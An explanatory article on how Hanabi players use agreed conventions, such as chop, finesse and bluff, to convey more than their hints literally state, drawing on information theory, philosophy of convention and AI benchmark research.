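# How Hanabi players use agreed conventions to pass more information than their hints state

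## The rules of Hanabi and the shortage of hints

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza created it, and it came out in 2010. In 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, the German award for the best board game of the year. The name is Japanese for fireworks, and the team tries to build five fireworks, one in each colour, by stacking cards in rising order.

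Players may not simply tell a teammate which cards that teammate holds. They can inform a teammate directly only by giving a hint, which points out all cards of one colour or one rank in that teammate's hand, and the team has a limited supply of hints. Regular players work around this limit with conventions. A convention is a shared rule that gives a move a meaning beyond what it states, and the team could have agreed on a different rule. In one common convention, a colour hint that points out several cards means "play the newest of them".

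### The deck and the three moves

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, yellow, green, blue and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a team of two or three, or four cards in a team of four or five, with the faces turned outward. The team starts with eight information tokens and three lives, which are storm tokens, fuses or red counters depending on the edition.

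On each turn a player must make one of three moves; passing is not allowed.

- **Hint.** The player spends an information token, names one colour or one rank, and points to every card in one teammate's hand that fits. Pointing to only one of two green cards is illegal. A team with no tokens left cannot hint.
- **Discard.** The player puts a card face up on the discard pile, which returns one token to the team, and draws a replacement. A team that already has all eight tokens cannot discard.
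- **Play.** The player lays down a card, often without knowing exactly what it is. If it is next in order for its colour, it joins that colour's stack. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile, the team loses a life, and no token comes back. Either way the player draws a new card.

A card is playable if it is next in order for its colour, so a player can play it now without losing a life. At the start, only 1s are playable. Once a red 1 has been played, the other two red 1s are useless and the red 2s become playable. Completing a colour with its 5 earns the team one extra hint token, unless the team already has all eight.

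The game ends at once when the team loses its third life, or when it completes all five stacks for the maximum of 25 points. Otherwise, after someone draws the last card, each player, including that one, takes one more turn. The game then ends, and the team scores one point for every card in the stacks.

Only 25 of the 50 cards can go into the stacks, so the other 25 are spares. The spares are unevenly spread, and the 5s have none. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives an example position in which both green 2s have been discarded. The team loses four points, because without a green 2 it can't play a green 3, 4 or 5. Players therefore use hints both to tell teammates what to play and to warn them not to discard the last copy of a card.

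On a strict reading, the rules forbid talking. The 2016 French rulebook from Cocktail Games, the original publisher, forbids teammates to comment on a player's turn or influence it, but then invites each group to set its own rules about communication. Online play is stricter, and *Gamehelphanabi*, the rules page on the large gaming site Board Game Arena, allows communication only through hints, plays and discards.

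### What a hint tells by the rules alone

The literal content of a hint is what a player can learn from it about their cards using only the rules. For example, "your first and third cards are red" identifies the colour of two cards. Because a hint must point out every matching card, it also means that the remaining cards are not red. Some AI papers call all of this grounded information.

Players can combine what a hint literally states with the cards they can see. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an example in which earlier hints have narrowed one card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. The partner's hand and the discard pile show one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Subtracting every visible copy leaves eight cards that the hidden card could be: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5,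 one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. The red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable, so a player who had received hints about both colour and rank, and who counted perfectly, would still have only a three in eight chance of playing the card successfully.

Editions differ on whether a hint may touch no cards. Nelson's *Hanabi*, an English translation of the 2012 German edition, gives "You have no blue cards" as a legal hint. Bauza's *Hanabi Rules*, the English text of 2013, forbids such hints because there is nothing to point at. Board Game Arena allows them. Bard and colleagues adopted the ban, and much AI research has followed that choice.

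The ban on naming a colour or rank that is absent from the hand can reduce the number of hints a player can choose from. If a teammate holds red 1, red 3, blue 1, blue 4 and white 1, the player can name any of three colours or three ranks, which makes six possible hints. Without the ban, the player could name any of five colours or five ranks, which makes ten. The ban also makes the list of legal hints depend on the hand, which is inconvenient for teams that want to use the choice of hint itself as a signal.

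### Twenty-nine hints for twenty-five cards

Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards. When the deck runs out, the two players hold ten cards between them. At best, each can play one of these on their final turn, so eight cards are never discarded for a token. That leaves 50 − 25 − 8 = 17 discards, each worth one hint. The team also starts with eight tokens and regains one for each completed colour, but it can use only four of these bonus tokens because completing the fifth colour ends the game. The total is 17 + 8 + 4 = 29.

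Larger teams have fewer hints, since more cards are left in their hands at the end. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi*, a strategy guide by players, counts the leftover cards for each team size, and the maximum number of hints can be calculated from that count.

| Players | Cards per hand | Cards left over at the end | Useful discards | Most hints possible | Hints per card played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
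| 2 | 5 | 8 | 17 | 29 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 22 | 0.88 |

Real games fall below these maximums because a failed play uses up a card without returning a token, and completing a colour while all eight tokens are available earns no token.

Fully describing a card takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank. Describing all 25 one at a time would take 50 hints, and a team has at most 29. According to Board Game Arena's rules page, a team therefore has to agree on a convention.

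The count shows only that a team has too few hints to describe its cards routinely and in full. Players have to use one hint for several cards or act on partial knowledge, and they usually do both. For example, if a player holds three 1s of different colours at the start of the game, a single hint that they are 1s lets the player play all three without knowing which colour each one is.

### The same shortage in bits

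Information is measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of eight equally likely cards takes three bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, learning that one with probability p is true gives log₂(1/p) bits. The average of this quantity over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy, which is the amount of information a player lacks.

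Consider one unknown card from a full deck. Its colour is equally likely to be any of five, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Its rank is a 1 with probability 0.3, a 2, 3 or 4 with probability 0.2 each, and a 5 with probability 0.1. The entropy of the rank is therefore

0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 3 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.52 + 1.39 + 0.33 ≈ 2.25 bits.

Every colour has the same mix of ranks, so knowing a card's colour doesn't help a player guess its rank, or vice versa. The two figures can therefore be added, which gives about 4.57 bits for an unknown card. A hand of five carries nearly 23 bits.

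Suppose a teammate gives that fresh hand the hint "red" and it touches one card. The player gains 2.32 bits about that card. Each of the other four cards now has four possible colours instead of five, which is worth log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits, per card. The hint's literal content is therefore roughly 3.6 bits out of 23, and more than a third of it comes from ruling out red on cards that the player may well discard later.

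The amount of information in a hint is a poor guide to its value. Bard and colleagues point out that telling a player about four blue cards conveys more information than telling another about a single 1, yet early in the game the 1 is the better hint because that player can act on it at once. A player most needs to know whether a card is playable. Before any card has been played, 15 of the 50 cards are playable, so the answer carries only 0.88 bits of information, less than a fifth of what is needed to identify the card fully. If a team could use its hints to answer questions like this one, the shortage would seem much less severe. But the rules allow no hint that means "play this", so players have to read that meaning into a hint about colour or rank.

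### Scores, and Hanabi as a test for AI

Published Hanabi results need some care because they use two ways of scoring a team that loses its third life. Strict scoring, which follows the German rulebook, Abacusspiele's *Hanabi Regel* (2021), gives that team 0 points however many cards it has played. Lenient scoring, which Fukushima and colleagues call partial, counts the cards played before the end. A team that loses its last life with 20 cards on the table therefore scores either 0 or 20. The choice also affects how a team should play when it has one life left, because a misplayed card loses all its points under strict scoring but only the chance to score more under lenient scoring.

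Average scores also don't show how often a player gets a perfect score. In the two-player tests that Bard and colleagues report, the rule-based program SmartBot averaged 22.99 points and another, FireFlower, averaged 22.56. But FireFlower, which its programmer had designed to win outright, finished 52.6% of its games with a perfect 25, compared with 29.6% for SmartBot.

Those tests come from the 2019 paper that made Hanabi a standard problem in AI research. Programs for the game had appeared in the literature since 2015. In the 2019 paper, Bard and colleagues, most of them at Google's DeepMind and Google Brain laboratories, proposed Hanabi as a benchmark and released free software for training and testing agents. Unlike chess, Go and poker, which set players against each other, Hanabi requires cooperation between players who each know something different. The players have no separate channel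 for talking freely, so every message uses up a move.

Researchers test Hanabi agents in two ways. In self-play, copies of one agent, or agents trained together, fill all the seats. In cross-play, agents trained or built independently play together. For two players, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score as the average over both seating orders. Bard and colleagues used strict scoring and noted that much earlier work had not. They expected the choice of scoring to matter little in self-play, where agents don't misread their partners, but found that it mattered considerably when agents played with unfamiliar partners.

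Researchers still use Hanabi, although Wolski and colleagues ran their experiments on Yokai, a newer benchmark that its designers offer as an alternative. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) put language models in teams of five to test how well they infer the reasons for each other's hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, while specialised agents reach about 24 in two-player self-play. Ramesh and colleagues did not score lost games as zero, and doing so could only widen the gap.

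Among the programs that Bard and colleagues tested, the teams with the fewest hints got the best results. The rule-based program WTFWThat averaged 24.89 points with five players, under strict scoring, and 91.5% of its games were perfect. Five players have at most 22 hints for the 25 cards they need to play. With two players, who may have as many as 29 hints, the same program averaged 19.45. The number of hints evidently matters less than how much information a team conveys with each one. WTFWThat uses an arithmetic code to inform every teammate with a single hint. Human teams have their own techniques, such as the finesse, in which one hint gets two cards played. How do teams reach near-perfect scores with so few hints, and how much of their success depends on all the players having agreed on how to read them?

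## Literal content, inferred intent and agreed meaning

A hint can convey more than it states because a teammate also learns from the choice to give it. The player giving the hint can see the teammate's whole hand, and could have named a different colour, given a hint to someone else or discarded a card. Anyone who knows how that player chooses can infer information about the cards from the choice.

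*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2019) describes two levels of meaning in a hint. The first is its literal content, which would be just as informative if the player had chosen the hint at random. The second is what teammates can infer from the player's choice of that hint over other moves, and a hint chosen at random carries none of it.

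This second level includes both intent that a thoughtful partner can infer unaided and meaning that exists only because the team agreed on it. Suppose a player hears "your third card is red" at the start of a game. Literally, the third card is red and the other cards aren't. A thoughtful newcomer would reason that nobody uses a hint token on a useless card, so the third card is probably a red 1, and would play it. But if the team has agreed that "red" means "play your newest card", a team member would play the newest card instead, and the third could be any red card.

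### How a move changes the odds

A player's policy is their full rule for choosing a move in every situation they can meet. Teammates who know the policy can update their beliefs exactly. They start from the public belief, which is the set of probabilities that anyone could compute from what all the players know in common. For every hand the receiver might hold, they check whether the policy would have led to the move they saw. They strike out the hands for which it would not, and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

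P(hand | move) = P(hand) × 1[the policy makes this move with this hand] ÷ P(move)

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. P(move) is the total prior probability of the hands that meet the condition. If the policy involves chance, the probability of making the move with that hand replaces the 1 or 0. Foerster and colleagues built this rule into the Bayesian Action Decoder, an agent that learns its own conventions during training.

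In *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba describe an earlier program that uses the same idea, built by Osawa and dated 2015. It lists every hand it might hold, works out which hint it would have given for each in its partner's place, and rules out the hands that would have led to a different hint from the one it received. This works only if the partner chooses hints the same way. It is also slow, because 25 kinds of card in five positions make nearly ten million combinations. Foerster and colleagues check a random sample of hands instead.

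Suppose that on the first turn of a two-player game, a team follows the rule that a player hints red exactly when their partner's newest card is playable. Assume for now that the edition allows hints that touch no cards, so the red hint is always available. Only 1s are playable at this point, and 15 of the 50 cards are 1s.

| Partner's newest card | Probability before the hint | Hint under the rule | Probability after "red" | Probability after any other hint |
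|---|---|---|---|---|
| A playable 1 | 0.3 | Red | 1 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.7 | Any other | 0 | 1 |

A red hint gives the partner log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits, about whether the newest card is playable. Any other hint gives log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits. The red hint gives more information because it is less likely. The average is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.88 bits. This equals the partner's initial uncertainty, so under this rule the partner always learns whether the card is playable.

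The hint's literal content adds to this. If the red hint touches the newest card, the partner knows that the card is a red 1 and has gained 1.74 + 2.32 = 4.06 bits about it. If the hint touches only other cards, the newest card is a 1 in one of the four remaining colours. Without the agreed rule, a newest card touched by a red hint would still have only a three in ten chance of being a 1.

The 0.3 chance is based on public information, and each player can refine it privately from the cards they see. A partner who sees two 1s among the sender's five cards knows that 13 of the other 45 cards are 1s, so the partner's starting chance is 0.29.

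### Learning from the hints that nobody gave

Under this rule the partner learns something from every hint, including one about 4s that seems unrelated to the newest card. Discards can be informative too. If the team applies the rule whenever it has a hint token, a player who sees a teammate discard instead of hinting red can conclude that their own newest card is not playable. Bard and colleagues make the general point that players who share a convention can infer from a missing signal that they are not in a situation that calls for it.

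Silence is weaker evidence when a player might have had another reason for it. If the team has run out of tokens, a discard gives no information about the newest card, because the player couldn't have given a hint. If the sender would pass over a playable newest card half the time to deal with something more urgent, silence lowers the chance that the card is playable from 0.3 to about 0.18 (0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7)).

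Players can infer more than a hint states without any agreed rule. In a four-player position that Bard and colleagues discuss, one player holds a red 1, which is playable, and a yellow 1, which is not. A teammate identifies the red card by its colour. Its owner can infer that the card is playable, and can then ask why the teammate didn't name the rank, which would have made this plain. A likely reason is that naming the rank would also have pointed out a 1 that the owner should not play, so the owner learns something about a card that the hint did not identify.

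The ban on empty hints means the red rule cannot always be followed. A five-card hand from a full deck contains no red card about 31% of the time, and the sender then cannot legally give the red hint that would signal that the newest card is playable. If the sender gives some other hint in such cases, a red hint still guarantees that the newest card is playable, but any other hint leaves a chance of 0.3 × 0.31 ÷ (0.3 × 0.31 + 0.7), or about 12%, that it is. The average information a hint gives about whether the newest card is playable falls from 0.88 bits to 0.47.

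A better solution is a signal that is always available. Every hand contains at least one colour and one rank, so the team could agree that naming a rank means "your newest card is playable" and naming a colour means it isn't. That code conveys the full 0.88 bits whatever cards the partner holds.

### Meaning that a partner can work out

All these calculations assume that the receiver knows the sender's policy. Newcomers don't, so they have to guess it by asking what a sensible partner would do. The British philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how people do this in conversation.

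In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice introduced the word "implicature" for something a speaker implies without stating. In one of his examples, a driver mentions being out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't stated that the garage is open, but the reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut. The driver therefore infers that it is open, or at least that it may be.

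Grice's Cooperative Principle is that people normally contribute what the purpose of their exchange requires. He grouped its maxims under four headings: quantity (give enough information, but not too much), quality (be truthful), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). An implicature is what a listener must assume the speaker thinks in order to keep believing that the speaker is cooperating. Grice saw the same expectations in practical work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

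Hints fit this account well. The rules of Hanabi already enforce truthfulness, so the receiver mostly has to think about relevance, that is, why the teammate gave this hint and why now. But a player can't cancel an implicature by adding a few words, as a speaker can with "but I don't know if it's open". A player who hints at a card as a warning can't add "but don't play it yet", and has to rely on the teammate to work that out from the position.

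Eger and colleagues built a Hanabi agent on the maxims of relation and manner. The agent assumes that people will play a hinted card if, as far as they know, it could be playable, and will otherwise discard it if it could be a spare. Before giving a hint, the agent predicts the partner's response and rejects any hint that might lead them to play or discard the wrong card.

They tested two versions against a baseline adapted from one of Osawa's simpler programs, which gives hints for their literal content and sometimes at random. The "intentional" version gives hints with an implied meaning but plays only cards it knows are playable. The "full" version also reads implied meaning into its partner's hints. Each pairing played 10,000 simulated games under lenient scoring.

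| Pairing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full with full | 17.1 |
| Intentional with full | 14.6 |
| Baseline with baseline | 12.8 |
| Intentional with intentional | 12.6 |
| Baseline with full | 6.9 |

Implied meaning helped only when the partner looked for it. Two intentional agents gave each other well-chosen hints but then waited to be certain, which they never were. The full agent did worst with the baseline because it inferred intentions from hints that the baseline had given without any.

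Eger and colleagues then recruited 224 people, each of whom played a first game with one of the three agents. Teams with the intentional agent scored significantly higher than teams with the baseline. The full agent had slightly higher peak results but also many poor games, and its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only across all 1,211 games the participants eventually played.

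Liang and colleagues (2019) also based a Hanabi agent on Grice's maxims and tested it with people. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) reports that average scores with human partners were around 15 points in both this study and the one by Eger and colleagues. So people and programs can cooperate through implied meaning without agreeing on anything first, though they score far lower than specialised agents do in self-play.

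The experiment by Eger and colleagues is weaker evidence about what complete newcomers would infer, because they recruited through social media and board-game forums, and 148 of their participants said they played board or card games very often. Some of these players may have treated a hinted card as playable out of habit.

### Meaning that a team settles

The American philosopher David Lewis analysed shared habits of this kind in his book *Convention* (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he started from the coordination problem, in which people have several ways to match their actions for mutual benefit. For example, two friends want to meet for dinner and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they choose the same one.

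Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of solving a recurring problem like this. Everyone follows it and expects the others to, and they all have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. It is self-sustaining because each person wants to follow it if the others do. It is arbitrary because each person would have wanted to follow some incompatible alternative if the others had followed that instead. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

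"Red means play your newest card" meets every condition. Teammates share a single score, so their preferences agree. "Blue means play your newest card" would have worked equally well, but a player who switches to it alone will make the team lose lives. Common knowledge matters too. If both players have read the same strategy guide but the receiver doesn't know that the sender has read it, the receiver can't safely play the newest card after a red hint. A sender who suspects this doubt has good reason not to give the hint.

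For Lewis, a convention does not require an explicit agreement. Canaan and colleagues likewise note that Hanabi conventions can emerge gradually within a group or by formal agreement. A family that has always played its newest card after a red hint has a convention, even if nobody proposed it.

### A lone red card and a rule that nobody could guess

In the position that Bard and colleagues discuss, a player whose only red card is a 1 receives the hint "red". From the literal hint, the player learns only which card is red. Before counting visible cards, that card has a three in ten chance of being a 1. The player can infer more because the hint used a token and the sender could have pointed out another teammate's playable blue 1 instead. The sender must have thought the red card at least as useful, and at that stage a red card is most useful if it is a 1.

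This reasoning uses the same update rule, but with an estimated policy instead of a known one. If the owner thinks a partner is ten times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable as when it isn't, the chance that it is playable rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 10 ÷ (0.3 × 10 + 0.7), or 0.81. Many players would risk a life at those odds. Bard and colleagues write that even beginners confidently play partly identified cards in their first game, but they give no measurements.

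Grice required that a listener be able to work out an implicature by argument. The convention "red means play your newest card" does not meet this requirement, because no argument leads from "your third card is red" to "your newest card is playable". A newcomer given that hint would play the third card. Canaan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a yellow hint tells a player to play their second card. A team could assign one colour to each of five positions in 120 ways. All of them would work equally well, because each colour has the same set of numbered cards, so an outsider would have no reason to guess one over another.

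Many conventions fall between these cases. When a colour hint touches several cards, a newcomer may well infer that one of them is playable but still not know which. The newest is a reasonable guess, since its arrival would explain why the hint came now and not a turn earlier. But Eger and colleagues found no universally agreed convention and assumed that people would choose arbitrarily, although they knew of expert groups that always play the leftmost of several equivalent cards.

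### Is "a hinted card is playable" a convention?

Bard and colleagues treat this reading mainly as a product of theory of mind, the human ability to reason about what others believe and intend. A player can tell that a teammate lacks some information, and the teammate can tell why the player chose to supply it. *Combining ToM and Abduction* (2023) gives this approach some support, reporting higher scores and more efficient communication from Hanabi agents that infer the reasons for other players' moves.

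Canaan and colleagues list "hints should, if possible, identify playable cards rather than unplayable ones" among their examples of conventions. But they also say that most players who are told their leftmost card is a 2 will assume it is playable once some of the 1s have been played, and they explain this by the receiver's model of the other player. The programmer Arthur O'Dwyer takes a middle position in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), calling the reading a convention that is "non-trivial but still highly intuitive". He compares it to two friends who must meet in San Francisco without communicating. If they know that the place is City Hall, both will probably go to the main entrance. A side door would work just as well, but neither would expect the other to wait there.

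Treating hinted cards as playable is arguably a convention. Lewis's test is whether players would want to follow some incompatible rule if everyone else did, and in Hanabi such rules exist. The program WTFWThat uses hints as code numbers, so a hinted card need not be playable. A player who joined a team of such programs and played every hinted card would soon lose the game. Good play therefore doesn't require treating hinted cards as playable, even if most people start by doing so.

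These alternatives are hard for people to use, however. O'Dwyer considers this kind of arithmetic impractical for human players, although Bard and colleagues think that people could learn a simpler version. The difficulty matters under the philosopher Tyler Burge's revision of Lewis's account. Burge held that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, as long as they could have learned one with comparable effort. By that standard, "red means play your newest card" is plainly conventional, because using "blue" instead would be no harder to learn. "A hinted card is playable" is much less clearly conventional, because its alternatives are harder to learn.

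Some philosophers avoid the choice by treating arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman relate it to how likely a solution is to emerge and to last. Cailin O'Connor considers only how likely it is to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least slightly conventional. This view suits Hanabi best, because if many separate groups of beginners took up the game, most would probably end up playing the cards that hints point out, while very few would settle on using a red hint to refer to the newest card.

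An inference can also turn into a rule. Grice allowed that an implicature might become part of a phrase's conventional meaning, though he thought any particular case would need special justification. Hanabi players who rely on inference will hesitate over a hint if they can't see why a teammate gave it. If the team has agreed that a hinted card is playable, the player who receives the hint can play the card at once, even without knowing the reason for the hint, and teammates can count on this when planning the next move.

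## Conventions that human players write down

The best-documented set of human Hanabi conventions belongs to the H-Group, a circle of online players that began in February 2016. Its members play on the website Hanab Live and agree on their conventions before the game begins. They wrote the conventions down as the list grew longer, according to the group's *About* page. The list now has 25 levels. Newcomers start with *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour, and many experienced players never need the highest levels.

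### Which card a hint is about

H-Group players keep their cards in the order they drew them, with the newest on the left (slot 1) and the oldest on the right. A player who has to discard gives up the oldest card that hasn't received a hint, which the group calls the chop. Pan and Sierra give an example with two five-card hands in *Towards Convention-Based Game Strategies*. Alice has received no hints, so her chop is slot 5. Bob has received hints about slots 1, 3 and 5, so his chop is slot 4. The rules allow each of them to discard any card, but because of the convention, teammates know which card will go next and can wait to give hints about a hand until a valuable card reaches the chop.

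When a hint touches several cards, the group treats only one as its focus. If the hint touches the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost card that no earlier hint had touched. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, the player can assume the other touched cards will eventually be useful. A player who hears "red" about slots 1 and 3 of an otherwise unhinted five-card hand acts on slot 1 and keeps slot 3 for later.

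A hint is normally either a play hint or a save hint. A play hint means that the focused card is playable, or will be once teammates have played the cards that lead up to it. A save hint means that the player should keep the card. Only the chop is at risk of being discarded, so only the chop can receive a save hint, and the group restricts which cards qualify. Members save a 5 by naming its rank, and save a 2 the same way if no other copy is in sight. They can save the last remaining copy of any other card by colour or rank. The group saves 5s and last copies because losing one lowers the maximum score. H-Group's *Save Clues* presents the rule about 2s as something members agree on because 2s matter so much for reaching 25 points consistently.

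Some hints could still mean either "play this card" or "keep it". In one H-Group example, Bob has a hinted 5 in slot 5, which makes slot 4 his chop. Alice hints blue and touches only slot 4. The team needs the blue 2 next, and one of the two blue 4s is in the discard pile. Bob's card could be the blue 2, which he should play, or the last blue 4, which he should keep. It can't be the blue 5, because Alice would have saved that with a rank hint. Bob notes both possibilities, holds the card and discards another one. Waiting delays the team if the card is the blue 2, but if he played the last blue 4 by mistake, the team would lose a life and two points.

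### Two cards played for one hint

Alice can also give a play hint about a card before the lower cards of its color have been played. She is then promising that the team holds the missing cards. For example, if no one has played the red 1 or the red 2, a play hint about a red 3 means that the team holds both.

The hinter's teammates first look for the missing cards among their own hinted cards. If the team needs a red 2 and Bob holds a card that he knows only to be red, he plays it, which is called a prompt. If several hinted cards fit, he starts with the leftmost. If none fits, he plays his leftmost unhinted card, which is called a finesse.

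Suppose that three players are on their first turn. Alice sees these hands, and her own happens to contain no 1s.

| Player | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 (chop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Red 1 | Green 4 | Blue 3 | Yellow 4 | White 3 |
| Cathy | Blue 4 | Red 2 | Green 3 | Yellow 3 | White 4 |

1. Alice spends one token to hint red to Cathy, which touches slot 2. Literally, the hint gives Cathy the colour of one card and rules out red for the other four. It contains nothing about Bob's hand.
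2. Bob sees that Cathy's card is the red 2, which isn't playable yet. It isn't on her chop either, so Alice can't be saving it. She must be promising a red 1. Bob sees none in Alice's hand or Cathy's, so he must have it himself. He has no hinted cards, so he plays slot 1, and it is the red 1.
3. Cathy could see Bob's red 1 all along. Her own red card might have been another red 1, which she could play at once, or the red 2, which would have to wait for Bob. When Bob plays a card that nobody had hinted at, she knows it is the red 2, and she plays it.

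The team has played two cards for one token, instead of the two tokens it would have taken to point out each card directly. A three-player team has at most one hint for each card it needs to play, so every finesse frees a token for saving another card.

Bob also has to respond to the finesse immediately. If he discards instead, Cathy will conclude that she has the red 1 and misplay her red 2. H-Group's *The Finesse* therefore advises players in Bob's position to play the finessed card at once, even if they have another important card to play or a good hint to give.

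### What the receiver believes before and after a bluff

Alice can use a finesse only if another player holds the next card in the same colour as the one she wants Bob to play. Often Bob's leftmost card is playable but nobody holds the next one. Alice can then use a bluff, which relies on an unrelated card.

In an example from H-Group's *Level 11*, the team has played all the 2s. Bob's leftmost card is a blue 3 and Cathy has a red 4. Alice hints red to Cathy, touching the red 4. Bob reasons, as he would in a finesse, that the red 4 needs a red 3 and that he must have it because he can't see one. He plays his leftmost card, and it turns out to be the blue 3, which is also playable.

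| Belief | Before Bob plays | After Bob plays |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, about his leftmost card | It is the red 3 | It was the blue 3, and Alice bluffed |
| Cathy, about her red card | It is the red 3 and she should play it | It is the red 4 and she should keep it |

Cathy changes her mind because a blue card came in response to a red hint. Under the group's basic rule, a bluff must use a card that is one step away from playable, so her card can only be the red 4. With one token, Alice has prompted a successful play and fully identified a second card, although she named only its colour. Once someone plays the red 3, Cathy can play her red 4 without another hint.

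Alice's hint was true, as the rules require, but she misled Bob about what it implied. The H-Group calls this a fib and allows it if the false belief disappears on the next turn. If the false belief would last longer, the group calls it a lie and forbids it. Alice may therefore bluff only the player immediately after her.

Allowing bluffs weakens the finesse slightly. In the first-turn example, Bob can no longer be sure that his leftmost card is the red 1, because Alice could have given the same hint if it were any other 1. This doesn't hurt him, because he should play the card either way and will see what it is then.

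Allowing more kinds of bluff gives players more opportunities to bluff, but the receiver learns less each time. H-Group's *Level 13* covers further kinds that use cards two or three steps away from being playable. In one example, nobody has played anything yet and one red 4 is in the discard pile. Alice hints red to Cathy, and Bob plays a blue 1. With the basic bluff alone, Cathy would know that she had the red 2, but with the extra kinds, her card could be the red 2, 3 or 4. Board Game Arena's current tips page has an even broader rule, which lets a bluff point to any card of the hinted colour that the team still needs.

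### The cost of reserving moves

A team that gives a hint a special meaning can no longer use it in the ordinary way. According to H-Group's *The Two Types of Clues*, a player who can give neither a valid play hint nor a valid save hint must discard. Suppose Bob has a blue 4 in slot 2, the blue stack is at 1, and Alice has hint tokens to spare. She might want him to know about the card early, but if she hints blue and Bob sees no blue 2 or 3 elsewhere, he will either play the card as the blue 2 or start looking for missing cards in his own hand.

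Hints that name rank 5 have especially many possible meanings. Such a hint can save a 5 on the chop. If the 5 is next to the chop, the hint can instead protect the chop card, which it doesn't touch. It can also be a stall, a hint given mainly to avoid discarding. At the advanced levels, naming rank 5 never means "play this 5" while the score is ten or less in a five-colour game. So if the red stack reaches 4 while the score is still that low, Alice has to name red to get the red 5 played.

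Members also give up some freedom over their own cards. A player with several 1s from the opening hand normally plays them from right to left, except that a 1 on the chop goes first. Players who skip one of them are telling the next player to protect their chop card, so they can't start with a different 1 just because they prefer to. For other playable cards, H-Group's *Level 12* advises players not to read much into an unexpected order. Players at level 25, however, must follow a strict order, and by departing from it they can promise that a teammate holds the next card.

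More than one convention can apply to the same hint, so the H-Group ranks them. The player who must respond considers a direct play hint first, then a prompt, then a finesse, and finally a bluff. If several interpretations are still possible, they assume the one that requires the fewest plays of unhinted cards, and if those tie, the one that requires the fewest prompts.

Suppose the team has played all the 1s and Alice hints blue to Donald, touching a blue 3. Bob sees a blue 2 in Cathy's leftmost slot. Alice could be finessing Cathy or bluffing Bob, so Bob must assume the finesse and not play a card in response. Even if his leftmost card is playable, Alice can't use this hint to get him to play it. Once a player has reacted, though, everyone assumes a bluff if it is unclear whether the played card connects to the hint.

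A hint's meaning can also depend on context. In an example from H-Group's *Special Bluffs*, Alice hints red to Bob about a card he already knows is a 4. Normally this can require him to play an unhinted card, but if Alice is stalling, the hint may mean only that the card is red. The group therefore keeps a table of which kinds of stall are allowed at each of four degrees of urgency. The highest degree applies when the team has all eight tokens, because the rules then forbid a discard.

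These priorities are hard to program as well as to memorise. Pan and Sierra propose translating written conventions into logical rules for software agents. They note that earlier work assigned priorities by hand, and they expect larger sets of conventions to need at least partly automatic methods.

### When one player misreads a move

The H-Group forbids bluffs that imitate a prompt, and its example shows how a successful play can still lead to disaster. The red and blue stacks are both at 1. Bob knows that one of his cards is a 2, but not its color. Alice hints red to Donald, touching a red 3.

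Bob sees no red 2 elsewhere and concludes that his 2 is red. He plays it successfully, but it is the blue 2. If he had played an unhinted card, the mismatch would have exposed a bluff. But he might have had another reason to play a hinted 2, so Cathy doesn't suspect one. She can't see a red 2 either and concludes that Alice is finessing her. She plays her leftmost card, which is the blue 5. The team loses a life and the only blue 5, and its best possible score falls to 24. The H-Group blames Alice, because nothing revealed the bluff in time.

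False beliefs can also spread without an immediate misplay. In the Board Game Arena forum thread *The difference between promise bluff and double bluff*, a player called Blacktango describes Alice giving Donald a white hint about his white 3 when nobody holds a white 2. After Bob responds by playing a card of another colour, Bob, Cathy and Donald each believe they hold the white 2, and only Alice knows they are wrong. Bob thinks it is in his next slot, and Donald thinks it is the card Alice pointed to.

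Experienced players sometimes reject efficient hints that a teammate might fail to work out. Evan Chen, who has written about his years with the H-Group, warns that even the best hint in theory can lose the game this way. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* tells newcomers that mistakes caused by complexity often outweigh the gains from elaborate moves. The group recommends playing at least 100 to 200 games before adding bluffs.

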